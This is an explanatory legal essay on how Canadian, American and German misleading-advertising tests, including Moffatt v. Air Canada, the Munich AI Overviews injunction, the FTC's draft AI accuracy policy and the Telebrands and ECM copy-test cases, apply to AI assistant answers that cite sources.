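Viceroy (1975), an older Ontario decision, is even closer to the problem of linked sources. A home manufacturer's catalogue gave the impression that a one-story house had two stories, though a person with enough expertise could have discovered the truth from the specification sheet, the price list and the architectural symbols on the floor plan. The Ontario Court of Appeal did not assume an especially trusting reader, but held that a catalogue would still be deceptive if it misled the average person it was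 meant for (Banicevic, *Assessing General Impression Under the Competition Act*).

### Chatr and the right reader for a technical product

In 2010 the Commissioner of Competition, who heads the federal Competition Bureau, took Rogers Communications to court over advertisements for its Chatr mobile phone service. Rogers claimed that Chatr had fewer dropped calls than new wireless carriers and that its customers had "no worries about dropped calls". After the Supreme Court decided *Richard v. Time*, the Commissioner argued that the judge should read these claims as a credulous and inexperienced consumer would.

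Justice Marrocco of the Ontario Superior Court accepted only part of this argument in 2013. He started with the Supreme Court's consumer, then considered who was likely to buy the service. These buyers wanted unlimited calls and texts and already knew about flat fees, calling zones and plans without fixed terms, so it made little sense to call them inexperienced with mobile phones. But they lacked the technical knowledge to assess claims about network performance. Marrocco therefore chose a consumer who was "credulous and technically inexperienced". In the end, he didn't find the dropped-call claims misleading.

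This approach suits an assistant that answers all kinds of people. Suppose a nurse and a parent each ask about the dose of a children's medicine, and the answer gives the usual dose without mentioning that it depends on weight. If the nurse has mentioned her job, an evaluator can reasonably assume that she knows to check the child's weight, but the parent may not know this. Yet the nurse could be as inexperienced as the parent if she asked about mortgage penalties, so the evaluator has to consider what each reader knows about the subject of the question.

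### Cineplex and the part of the page people see first

The most important recent federal case concerns movie tickets. In June 2022 the theater chain Cineplex began charging many customers $1.50 to book online, according to CP24's *Cineplex aims to challenge latest drip pricing decision before Supreme Court* (2026). Members of its loyalty program paid $1, and subscribers to its CineClub plan paid nothing. The Competition Bureau argued that Cineplex was attracting customers with a price they couldn't get online, a practice known as drip pricing.

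Cineplex disclosed the fee on the page, but customers might have to scroll down to find it. The Competition Tribunal, a specialized federal court, treated the ticket prices visible without scrolling as the relevant claim. It also found that a strip fixed on the screen, together with a countdown timer, discouraged scrolling and "shrouded" the fee, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Cineplex Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition*.

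In September 2024 the Tribunal ordered Cineplex to pay $38.9 million, the amount it had collected through the fee up to December 2023, and prohibited similar conduct for 10 years (Competition Bureau, 2024). The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed Cineplex's appeal on January 21, 2026. *Cineplex Still Cashing In on Junk Fees Despite Record $38.9 Million Penalty* (Nowak, 2026) reports that the court rejected the arguments that customers could easily find the fee by scrolling and that the fee was optional because they could buy tickets at the theater. In mid-November 2026, Cineplex was still seeking permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. It doesn't have to pay until the appeals are over, and it may keep charging the fee if the fee is properly disclosed.

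Under the ruling, text that users must scroll down to see can still be relevant. Part of the case rested on a drip-pricing rule, under which a price is misleading if compulsory charges make it unattainable, but the Tribunal also found that Cineplex had broken the general ban on misleading claims. The site's design mattered too, because the timer gave people a reason to hurry. Most assistants don't put users under that kind of pressure, so the case against a long answer on an ordinary scrolling page would be weaker.

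The case that the answer misleads would be stronger if the interface showed only the first few lines until the user expanded it. The gym member might then see that refunds are available but miss the 10-day limit hidden below. Someone testing an assistant therefore can't judge an answer by its wording alone, because the same answer could be adequate on a large monitor and misleading on a phone.

### Does the credulous consumer belong in federal law?

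The dispute is older than *Richard v. Time*. In 1970 an Alberta court convicted a tobacco company whose display cards promised five dollars "in every pack" of a new cigarette. The packs contained contest cards that offered only a chance to win the money. The trial judge, borrowing from a 1944 American decision, held that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". An appeal judge upheld the conviction but rejected that description of the public. Banicevic points out that Quebec courts nevertheless later cited the case as authority for their credulous consumer.

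The next year, the federal government proposed a bill under which prosecutors would only have to prove that an advertisement would mislead "a credulous man". Critics called the idea a monstrous insult to the whole Canadian population, and the bill never passed. When Parliament changed the law in 1976, it used the words "general impression" and didn't specify a reader.

Banicevic infers that Parliament deliberately rejected the credulous standard for general use. Newman, who worked as a lawyer for the Competition Bureau, found evidence that complicates this inference. In its explanatory notes to a 1973 version of the bill, the government acknowledged dropping the phrase but predicted that courts would "apply the credulous man test where this is suitable". The history therefore shows that Parliament left the matter to judges, as Banicevic also accepts, but doesn't settle which standard they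 should apply.

The later cases give Banicevic more support. Judges applying the federal law usually asked what an average member of the intended audience would understand, and sometimes expected a lot of that person. In a 1980 case about overseas flights, the Ontario Court of Appeal assumed readers were literate, intelligent and unlikely to spend so much money without reading the advertisement carefully. In a dispute between courier companies, the judge decided business customers would understand the words "usually" and "up to" in a claim about savings. There were exceptions, such as a case Newman cites about an advertisement offering people $500 for stuffing a thousand envelopes, in which the judge thought Parliament meant to protect those who still dream.

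Newman, writing before the Chatr decision, expected some form of the credulous test to return after *Richard v. Time*. He argued that advertising works because people are willing to believe it, so the law should hold advertisers responsible when they exploit that willingness. Banicevic replied that the Supreme Court was interpreting a Quebec statute meant to protect vulnerable consumers, whereas the federal Act is also about competition and the market as a whole. She warned that, given the serious penalties, a credulous standard would make violations too easy to prove, particularly when buyers know the product well.

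Banicevic has the better argument on the existing law, because in Cineplex the Federal Court of Appeal considered the characteristics of the consumer "to Whom the Representation was Directed". That is closer to her audience-based test than to Newman's single credulous consumer. But her position is fairly close to Newman's. His credulous consumer can read and doesn't necessarily believe obvious exaggeration, such as a camera company's slogan "you always get your shot". Banicevic acknowledges that the distinction may look like semantics and matters mostly when the audience is more knowledgeable than the general public.

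Newman also draws a distinction that would be useful whichever side is right, between reasonably interpreting an advertisement in a certain way and reasonably believing it. He holds that only the interpretation has to be reasonable. OpenAI's warning that citations can be wrong might make a user less willing to believe an answer, but it wouldn't change what she takes the answer to mean. On Newman's view, such a warning does little to excuse an answer whose natural interpretation is false.

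### Where the Canadian and American readers part

Many texts would be judged the same way in the United States and Canada. Neither country requires proof that someone was actually misled, at least when a public agency brings a civil case, and neither treats literal truth as a complete defense. The gym answer would probably mislead the FTC's reasonable consumer, an average gym member under the federal Canadian Act, and Quebec's credulous consumer, because all three would take "refunds are available" as a yes.

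The verdicts are more likely to differ when background knowledge would correct the mistake. In the Trader Joe's case, the Ninth Circuit expected shoppers to work out that the "100%" manuka honey wasn't pure. Quebec's test assumes a credulous and inexperienced consumer who wouldn't work that out, so the seller could easily lose there. The federal Canadian test would probably give a result closer to the American one, since it depends on what honey buyers usually know. The tests could also disagree about an assistant that says a savings account "pays 5%" when the linked page limits that rate to the first three months. An experienced saver might suspect an introductory offer, but a credulous and inexperienced one would expect the rate to last.

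The American test could be stricter than the Canadian one when readers understand a text differently. The FTC needs only a significant minority of reasonable consumers to take the false meaning, while Canadian courts usually imagine one typical consumer and describe the impression she would form. If a quarter of readers misunderstood an answer, the FTC could find it deceptive, but a Canadian judge might decide that the typical reader wasn't misled.

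The laws also differ on false impressions about trivial matters. American law and the federal Canadian Act both require materiality, but under the Supreme Court's two steps for Quebec, a court decides only what the impression is and whether it's true. If an answer about refunds also left the false impression that the gym's founder still owned it, that would count against the answer only under the Quebec test. However, a Quebec consumer who sues has to show a different form of materiality, which is that the practice could have influenced her behavior in making, changing or carrying out a contract.

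The American rule can be stricter than the Canadian one when a correction comes late. The FTC assumes that reasonable people may read only a headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a misleading one. The Supreme Court of Canada assumes a more trusting consumer, but one who reads the whole advertisement once. The earlier answer about a wild mushroom gives three paragraphs of recipes before warning that the mushroom is poisonous raw. The FTC could find this answer misleading because some people would stop reading at the recipes. A Quebec court would assume that the reader reached the warning, and might find the answer acceptable if the warning was plain enough to change her overall impression. But if she had to scroll past two screens of recipes on her phone to see it, the reasoning in Cineplex would favor finding the answer misleading.

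## Rulings and proposals on AI answers that link to sources

The companies in the advertising cases wrote their own letters, labels and commercials, but software writes an AI assistant's answer, often from other people's pages, and the company that runs it may deny that the words are its own. Air Canada argued this before a British Columbia tribunal, and Google made a similar argument before a court in Munich. Both companies also argued that people could have checked the linked pages. They lost on both points, but each answer contained false statements, so neither decision settles how to treat an answer in which every sentence is supported.

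### Moffatt and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot said that passengers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

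The words "bereavement fares" in the answer were a highlighted, underlined link to an Air Canada page titled "Bereavement travel". The answer contradicted the correct rule on that page, which was that the airline did not accept requests after the trip was over.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund on November 17. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they didn't accept.

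In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the dispute as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading" representation, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

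The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. In paragraph 28 of the decision, Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot" or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer, and accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if they had known they would pay full fare. He awarded $650.88, his estimate of the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

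Paragraph 28 is too narrow to establish that a link can never make up for a misleading answer. The chatbot was wrong on the one point that mattered to Moffatt, and anyone who compared its answer with the linked page would have found the error. Rivers also relied on the airline's failure to explain itself, so a company with a stronger explanation might do better. Air Canada invoked its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without giving Rivers a copy of the relevant part.

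The airline owned both the chatbot and the page, which made it hard to argue that customers should trust one over the other. By contrast, a gym member who asks ChatGPT about her gym's refunds has an obvious reason to trust the gym's own page over the answer. But she would still need a reason to suspect that the answer differs from the page.

The decision has limited weight in any case. Courts don't have to follow it, and Rivers decided it as a small claim on written submissions, with Moffatt representing himself and an employee representing the airline. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a grounded assistant in the modern sense.

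Rivers's list of what Moffatt had to prove includes the word "misleading", which is the most promising part of the ruling for answers that their sources support. Suppose the chatbot had written that Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares and that passengers have 90 days to send in refund forms, and that the airline's pages supported both sentences. A customer asking about a bereavement fare would naturally connect the two, much as buyers of Listerine connected germs with colds. Rivers's test could allow a claim over such an answer, and the customer would have no more reason to double-check it than Moffatt had.

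### Why the Munich court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's online shop produced damaging AI Overviews. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Two of the resulting Overviews began with "Yes". One stated that the business was known for dubious practices. The other reported signs of scams, including unexpected bills for services such as business listings, based on telephone calls that never took place. Both offered advice on what to do.

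The Overviews tied the publisher to other businesses. According to a sworn statement that Google didn't rebut, the publisher had no connection with them. The first source the Overviews listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publisher.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) issued an interim injunction in case 26 O 869/26. It barred Google from repeating most of the disputed statements about the publisher and a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

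Google argued that an Overview only displays other people's information, just as search results do. Under German case law, a search engine has to act on a result only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges rejected the comparison because the Overviews summarized and evaluated the pages in new words, under their own headings, and answered the search with a "Yes". Most importantly, the Overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

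They also pointed out that Google's argument would have left a gap in protection. The publisher couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages over a statement they had never made. If Google didn't have to answer for it either, except in obvious cases, the publisher might have no remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, observes that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability.

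Only some of these reasons apply to an accurate summary. Every Overview rewrites and arranges its sources, so a court could treat even a fully supported one as Google's own statement. But the Munich judges gave most weight to claims that appeared in no source, and they didn't have to decide whether rewriting alone would make an Overview Google's statement.

They also did not fully settle when Google's responsibility begins. They were willing to consider a rule that a company must check an Overview only after someone complains. The outcome would have been the same under that rule, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources.

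By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different Overviews, some of which warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The judges issued the injunction anyway, because Google's algorithms could produce the old statements again and the company had given no binding promise to prevent that. Evaluators should also be cautious about treating one corrected answer as proof that an assistant has stopped making a mistake.

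### Readers who could have checked

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an Overview is based on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they must check AI-generated information. The judges acknowledged that this might be true, but held that a company doesn't usually escape liability for a statement just because users could disprove it through further research.

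The judges compared users of Overviews with people who read only the front page of a magazine. German courts already protect such readers when a headline makes a complete statement that they can understand without the article inside. The judges reasoned that an Overview is complete in the same way. Nothing in the Overviews in this case suggested another possible meaning or unreliable content, so users would ordinarily have no reason to check them. The judges also noted that Google's argument weakened the case for its own product, because an Overview would be much less useful if people had to open every link to verify it.

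This is very close to the rule in the American cases on labels and fine print, that a shopper has to look further only if the first message is plainly incomplete. It doesn't depend on whether any sentence is false. The answer "refunds are available" is complete and understandable in the Munich court's sense, and the gym's page supports it.

By the same reasoning, a company might avoid the problem by stating the condition first. If the answer had begun "whether you can get a refund depends on when you joined", the member would have had a reason to read on or open the page. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes would probably help less, since it gives no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. But the judges did mention the lack of any sign of unreliability, and they didn't decide how much such a notice would have helped Google.

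### An inference the Munich court would not ban

The publisher also asked the court to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither Overview contained that claim. LG München I found that it was at most a judgment readers might form after reading them, and refused to ban it.

Under the German law the judges applied, a claim made "between the lines" is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot avoid inferring. The judges explained that a lower threshold would restrict free speech too much, because speakers would have to predict and disown every conclusion readers might draw.

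This threshold is far higher than the FTC's test, which is met when a significant minority of reasonable readers would be misled, or Canada's general impression test. The gym member's belief that she will get money back concerns a fact, but a court might not call it inescapable, because refunds can be available to some members and not to her. The answer could therefore be misleading under American and Canadian law but acceptable under the rule in this part of the Munich judgment.

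The difference arises partly because the Munich judges were weighing a company's reputation against freedom of expression, whereas consumer law protects the person who acts on the message. The judges' worry is still fair, since people evaluating assistants shouldn't expect an answer to anticipate every strange inference. It matters less when someone has asked a specific question. If a member's question shows that she wants her money back, the assistant can easily predict how she will interpret a sentence about refunds.

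The injunction is also a provisional ruling by a court of first instance. A higher court or a full trial could reach a different result.

### What the FTC assumes about AI users

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy broader than these decisions, which dealt with particular answers. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 for public comment. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, and both of the agency's commissioners voted to publish the draft.

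The proposal targets companies that secretly pursue goals their users don't share. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the agency argues that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes the main example, in which a developer trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts while advertising the product as accurate.

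The Commission begins by quoting marketing slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and infers that the industry has promised systems that aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It concludes that users expect the model to try its best on their question, with no hidden purpose. Users can change that expectation. According to the privacy association IAPP, the Commission accepts that someone may ask for deliberately inaccurate text, for instance as entertainment.

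Under the proposal, if a model invents a fact because of its technical limits, the Commission doesn't treat the error alone as deception, because the company hasn't steered the output. But if a company has steered its model's outputs, its reasons don't matter, and even complying with a state law doesn't excuse it.

A company may pursue other goals if it discloses them properly. The Commission would not accept a disclaimer buried in the terms of service or a single notice that later appears only in fine print. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reads the draft as requiring disclosures prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. The further the system departs from those expectations, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. This applies the agency's old principle about headlines and fine print to the aims of a whole product.

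The FTC (2026) said in its press release that the proposal was needed to protect consumers' expectations of objectivity and accuracy. It also cited concern about state laws and singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it believes pushes companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

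### Objections to the proposal

The most detailed criticism based on the agency's own standards comes from the lawyer Bilal Sayyed. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he supports the treatment of disclosures and the exclusion of technical errors, but argues that the Commission assumed an implied promise that it needed to prove. Under the 1983 policy and the Kraft decision, the Commission can find an implied claim without consumer evidence only when the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Sayyed doubts that a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner" clearly promises a system free of undisclosed aims. He would classify much of this language as puffery, vague praise that consumers don't take seriously.

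The Commission's main evidence about users is that more than 90% of the time they accept AI outputs without checking them, a figure it took from a Forbes column about Anthropic research. Sayyed answers that this may show that people rely on the systems, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. People could rely on an assistant while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The Commission concedes that systems often pursue several goals at once and that users often expect this.

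He is right that reliance and expectation differ, and the difference matters for linked sources too. A user who never opens a link may believe the answer is complete, or may not care enough to check. An evaluator can't tell which from the fact that she didn't click, and so has to ask people what they took the answer to mean.

Sayyed also objects that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for many requests. A question about a marriage or a disputed historical judgment may have several defensible answers, and the Commission can't measure distortion without a correct answer for comparison. He suggests limiting the theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted identified sources. That would make the proposal easier to enforce, but it would almost entirely fail to address answers that mislead even though sources support each sentence. An assistant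 that consulted the gym's page and linked to it would pass, even though it left out the 10-day limit.

Civil liberties groups made a more basic objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future filed joint comments. In a post about those comments, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The ACLU (2026) points out that people use AI models for many purposes, some of which involve speech or editorial activity that the First Amendment protects.

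The free-market Cato Institute warns that the FTC could punish companies for holding different views of the truth, or even for making a mistake. The warning about mistakes is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of technical errors. The warning about differing views is stronger, because nearly all of the agency's examples involve one political direction. Sayyed notes that they include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why users would expect those.

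In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center says the Commission falsely assumes that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. Sayyed says the Commission's only evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a news report about one employee's remarks.

These objections are weaker against a private evaluation than against a government agency. A researcher who publishes a finding that an answer is misleading doesn't compel anyone to change it, so the constitutional problem largely disappears. Defining accuracy is still difficult, though manageable for a gym's refund policy, where a page states the rule, and much harder for a summary of a political dispute.

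Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still in consultation. The latest step it records is the close of the comment period on July 31, 2026. A final version would explain how the Commission intends to use the existing ban on deception, but it wouldn't be a binding rule.

### Who would answer for the gym's refund answer

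If the gym runs the assistant on its own website, *Moffatt* suggests that the gym is responsible for the answer, whichever company built the underlying model. The member could also argue that the answer was misleading without being untrue. She would have difficulty showing a loss, because the gym never owed her a refund and damages for negligent misrepresentation only put people where they would have been without the misrepresentation. She would have to show that she acted on the answer, perhaps by cancelling a membership she would otherwise have kept. An evaluator doesn't need that proof, because the answer gives her a false belief about money whether or not she acts on it.

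If the answer appears in a Google Overview, the Munich judgment supports holding Google responsible for it and giving little weight to the link. But the judges were protecting a business from false statements about it, rather than protecting a reader from a bad decision. The gym might have a claim under that law if an Overview falsely called it a fraud, but the member who read an incomplete account of its refund policy would need to rely on another law.

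The FTC's proposal would probably not cover the gym answer. It compares a product's aims with its marketing, so it applies only indirectly to the impression left by one answer. Dropping the 10-day condition while shortening a page to three sentences doesn't necessarily show a hidden aim. The proposal fits much better if the company designed the assistant to omit unfavorable conditions when describing gyms that buy advertising. That undisclosed aim would be deceptive on the Commission's theory even if every sentence had support.

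An outsider can rarely tell these two situations apart from the answers alone. For instance, Huang and colleagues found that Google's Overviews used negatively worded pages unevenly, which could result from a deliberate choice or from the way the model summarizes. Applying the Commission's theory would require evidence about the system's design. The general American and Canadian tests for advertising are more useful because they depend on what the reader would believe, which an evaluator can study without knowing why the condition was missing.

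## How consumer surveys measure what an advertisement conveys

A copy test shows people an advertisement and asks what they took it to mean. American tribunals use copy tests when they can't determine what an advertisement means by reading it, or when they want to check their own reading. The results depend heavily on a few design choices, and companies have fought the FTC over most of them.

### Running a copy test

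The researcher first decides whose understanding matters. For an advertisement, that usually means people who might buy the product, so interviewers ask screening questions on topics such as age and recent purchases. They also turn away people who work in advertising or market research, who may notice things that ordinary buyers miss.

Researchers then randomly assign each person to a test group, which sees the real advertisement, or a control group, which sees a version without the feature suspected of misleading. The control version serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. Random assignment should roughly balance differences in education or prior beliefs between the groups.

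The interviewer begins with open questions, such as what the advertisement said or suggested. People answer in their own words, so the question can't introduce the claim. But they tend to mention the main message and stop, so open questions undercount the other messages they took away. The interviewer then asks closed questions about whether the advertisement made or implied a specific claim. These reveal beliefs that people didn't think to mention, but they also pick up guesses and yeses from people who agree with everything. To detect such answers, researchers include a few claims that the advertisement never made.

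Someone then codes the open answers by sorting them into categories. Finally, the researcher subtracts the control group's rate from the test group's.

In an invented example, a gym hands out a flyer with the line "Refunds available" on the front and a 10-day limit in small type on the back. A researcher recruits 400 adults who are thinking of joining a gym. Half see the real flyer (the test group), and half see a flyer without the refund line (the control group). The interviewer asks whether the flyer suggests that a member could get money back after three months. In the test group, 90 of 200 people (45%) say yes, compared with 30 of 200 (15%) in the control group. Those 30 people never saw the refund line, so they may assume that all gyms give refunds, or they may be guessing. The difference of 30 percentage points is the estimated effect of the line.

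Chance could easily shift that estimate. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 points. With 40 in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 11 to 49.

The effect being measured depends on the control. If the second flyer had kept the refund line and printed the 10-day limit beside it, the subtraction would have measured the effect of putting the limit on the back.

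### The Ab Force belt

In December 2001 Telebrands began selling the Ab Force, a $10 belt that used an electric current to make the abdominal muscles contract. Competitors were promising in infomercials that similar belts would trim the waist and replace exercise. Telebrands mostly avoided such promises, but its advertisements reminded people of "those fantastic electronic ab belt infomercials on TV", and its commercials showed muscular models wearing the belt. The company admitted that the belt didn't cause weight loss, build well-defined muscles or replace exercise, so the dispute was about whether the advertisements had implied that it did.

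Commissioner Leibowitz wrote the Commission's unanimous 2005 opinion in *In the Matter of Telebrands Corp., TV Savings, LLC, and Ajit Khubani*. He first identified the advertisements' claims from the ads alone, then checked his reading against a copy test by Michael Mazis, a marketing expert whom the agency's lawyers had hired.

Interviewers in shopping malls in nine regions recruited people who had bought something for massage, weight loss or muscle toning in the past year and had bought a product from a television advertisement. The test group watched the Ab Force commercial that Telebrands had aired most. The control group watched a different Ab Force commercial, which Mazis had edited. He cut a woman in a bikini, a man doing abdominal crunches, some of the models and the references to infomercials, and added the words "Ab Force for a relaxing massage". Both groups watched their commercial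 twice. Mazis then dropped 81 people who couldn't recall the product's name.

In answer to the open questions, 22.3% of the test group mentioned a leaner body, weight loss or something similar. The closed questions produced much higher figures, except for three about stomach ulcers, nausea and blood pressure, which the commercial didn't mention. At most 5% of people said yes to any of these, so the Commission had a second way to correct for careless answers. It could subtract 5 points from the test group's rate and ignore the control group.

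| Claim | Real commercial | Control commercial | Difference between the groups | Real commercial minus 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives well-defined abdominal muscles | 65.4% | 48.1% | 17.3 | 60.4% |
| Takes inches off the waist | 58.1% | 42.4% | 15.7 | 53.1% |
| Causes weight loss | 43.0% | 28.1% | 14.9 | 38.0% |
| Is an effective alternative to exercise | 39.1% | 28.6% | 10.5 | 34.1% |
| Removes fat deposits | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.9 (not significant) | 17.9% |

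Leibowitz accepted both corrections, but they give very different results. The ulcer question corrects for people who say yes to everything, but not for people who already believed that any such belt trims the waist. The control commercial corrects for both, but it probably subtracts too much, because it still contained the product's name and some of the models. The share of viewers who got each message from the commercial itself is probably between the two figures. For the claim about fat deposits, the choice of control could decide the case, since one shows no clear effect and the other shows nearly 18%.

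Telebrands argued that the survey was unreliable because people's existing beliefs about ab belts might have influenced their answers. Leibowitz agreed that the control was imperfect but said this helped the company, since every extra yes in the control group reduced the difference between the control and test groups. He also saw little sense in removing the influence of infomercials that Telebrands had deliberately asked viewers to remember. He limited that second argument to the facts of the case, and it would be much weaker against an advertiser that merely knew about a popular misconception.

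Telebrands offered no survey of its own. Judge Duncan (2006) noted in *Telebrands Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* that the company challenged only the breadth of the Commission's order on appeal. The appeals court therefore never reviewed the finding of deception.

### ECM BioFilms and the word "biodegradable"

ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it claimed would make plastic biodegrade faster. Manufacturers labeled bags, straws and takeout containers made with the additive "biodegradable." In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission decided that the word, used without qualification, implied that the plastic would break down completely in a landfill within five years. ECM didn't dispute that this claim would be false, but argued that no reasonable consumer understood the word that way. Both sides used surveys to support their positions.

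Stranch (2017), in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld the Commission's decision for the Sixth Circuit and described both surveys. The agency's expert, Shane Frederick of Yale, used Google Consumer Surveys, which blocks a web page until the visitor answers a question or pays. Each person answered one of 60 questions, and Frederick collected nearly 29,000 responses. About 13% of people thought a plain plastic bottle would decompose within five years, compared with 44% to 49% when the bottle was labeled "biodegradable." The label raised the figure from 16% to 44% for a plastic food container and from 21% to 41% for a plastic bag.

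ECM's expert, David Stewart of Loyola Marymount University, had interviewers telephone 400 people on landlines. One question was how long something biodegradable would take to decompose. Of those who answered with a number and a unit of time, 64% said five years or less. Stewart calculated that these people made up 23% of the whole sample. From the same answers, the Commission counted 30% and Frederick counted 35%. The four percentages differ because of how unclear answers were coded and who was left out of the total.

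ECM also argued that Frederick's coding biased the result because he excluded answers without a number and a unit. The Commission recalculated his figures, assuming that everyone who gave an unclear answer expected the plastic to last longer than five years. The percentages above come from that stricter count, so the objection does little to weaken them.

An administrative law judge had seen problems in Frederick's method and ruled that the agency hadn't proved the implied claim. The Commission reversed him, with one commissioner partly dissenting. Stranch gave the Commission's view of the surveys "great weight" and added that Stewart's results would have been enough without Frederick's.

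That last point is debatable, because Stewart's interviewers asked about the word in general, without showing anyone an advertisement or using a control. The resulting 23% isn't comparable to the differences Frederick measured. The two surveys are more persuasive together, because people answering a telephone and people trying to get past a pop-up are likely to make different kinds of mistakes.

ECM also argued that nothing biodegrades within five years, so people who expect it aren't reasonable consumers. Stranch replied that a belief doesn't have to be scientifically correct to be reasonable. Some plastics manufacturers had accepted ECM's five-year figure and repeated it to their own customers, and she saw no reason to expect more of shoppers.

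After the FTC revised its guidance in 2012, ECM qualified its claim, saying the plastic would biodegrade in "some period greater than a year". The Commission found this deceptive too, because mentioning a year suggested a time not much longer than that. In Stewart's survey, 24% of people inferred that the plastic would biodegrade in one year. ECM didn't appeal the finding about the new wording.

### How many misled people are enough

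The FTC never said what percentage of reasonable consumers makes up a "significant minority", so tribunals have decided case by case. In a 1973 case about Firestone, the Sixth Circuit wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. Leibowitz relied on that remark and on two decisions under the Lanham Act, a federal law that companies use to sue one another over trademarks and advertising. The courts in those cases had accepted 10% and 9% after subtracting the control result. Leibowitz based his own finding on differences of 10.5 to 17.3 points, while the differences in the Commission's ECM decision were 20 points or more.

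In practice, about 10% after subtraction has often been enough. Even less may be enough for an open question. Leibowitz quoted an advertiser's expert from an earlier case, who said that researchers often have to treat 8% to 10% as meaningful when people answer in their own words.

The argument for a low threshold is that even a small share of a large audience is many people. Telebrands sold more than 700,000 belts and accessories in under four months, and if even a tenth of the buyers had relied on a false impression, that would be tens of thousands of people. The objection is that some people will misread almost anything. ECM's lawyers at Emord complained that the Commission had rejected scientific facts in favor of its "significant minority" doctrine, and warned that the decision would substantially expand the agency's power.

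A good control addresses part of this objection. Some people would misread any version of the text, but they appear in both groups, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes them. A 10-point difference between two well-matched advertisements is therefore stronger evidence than a 10% error rate measured without a control. The comparison only helps if the control is a realistic alternative, such as the same advertisement with the condition stated clearly.

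### Whether disclosures correct the impression

Surveys can also test whether a disclosure corrects a misleading impression. In two experiments for the FTC, researchers showed people a promotion with a clearly visible disclosure and compared their answers with those of people who saw no disclosure.

Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, tested a booklet of 18 testimonials for a dietary supplement. Their 200 participants took supplements and had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain, and 80% were at least 60 years old. A control group read only a cover letter. The other five groups also read the booklet, and four of them saw a boxed disclosure in bold 14-point type on every page. One disclosure stated that the testimonials came from a few people and added, "You are not likely to have similar results."

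None of the disclosures significantly reduced the share of people who thought the promotion meant that the supplement worked, or that it would work for at least half of users. Without a disclosure, 71% thought it meant the supplement would ease breathing problems for at least half of the people who tried it, compared with 71% to 76% with a disclosure. Among people who saw only the letter, the figure was 12%, so most of the belief came from the testimonials. Only one of the 132 people who saw a disclosure mentioned it in answer to the open questions. When interviewers asked about it directly, between 27% and 48% could give the gist. People who read that the testimonials came from a few people were significantly more likely to mention a breathing, energy or pain claim in answer to the open questions than those who saw no disclosure (83% compared with 62%).

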